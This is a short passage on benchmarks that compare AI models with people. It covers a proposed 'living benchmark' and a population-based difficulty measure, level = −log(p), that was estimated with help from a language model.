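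Milestones that compare models with people are harder to maintain. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, but each new task needs new results from people. Romero and colleagues try to reduce this work by giving each question a difficulty level that doesn't depend on the rest of the test:

level = −log(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that could answer the question. With logarithms to base 10, a question that one person in 100 could answer is at level 2, whichever test it appears in. To estimate p, the researchers asked a language model to adjust test-takers' results for differences in age, schooling and other characteristics. The researchers could check these adjustments against groups whose results they already had, but not against the world's population.
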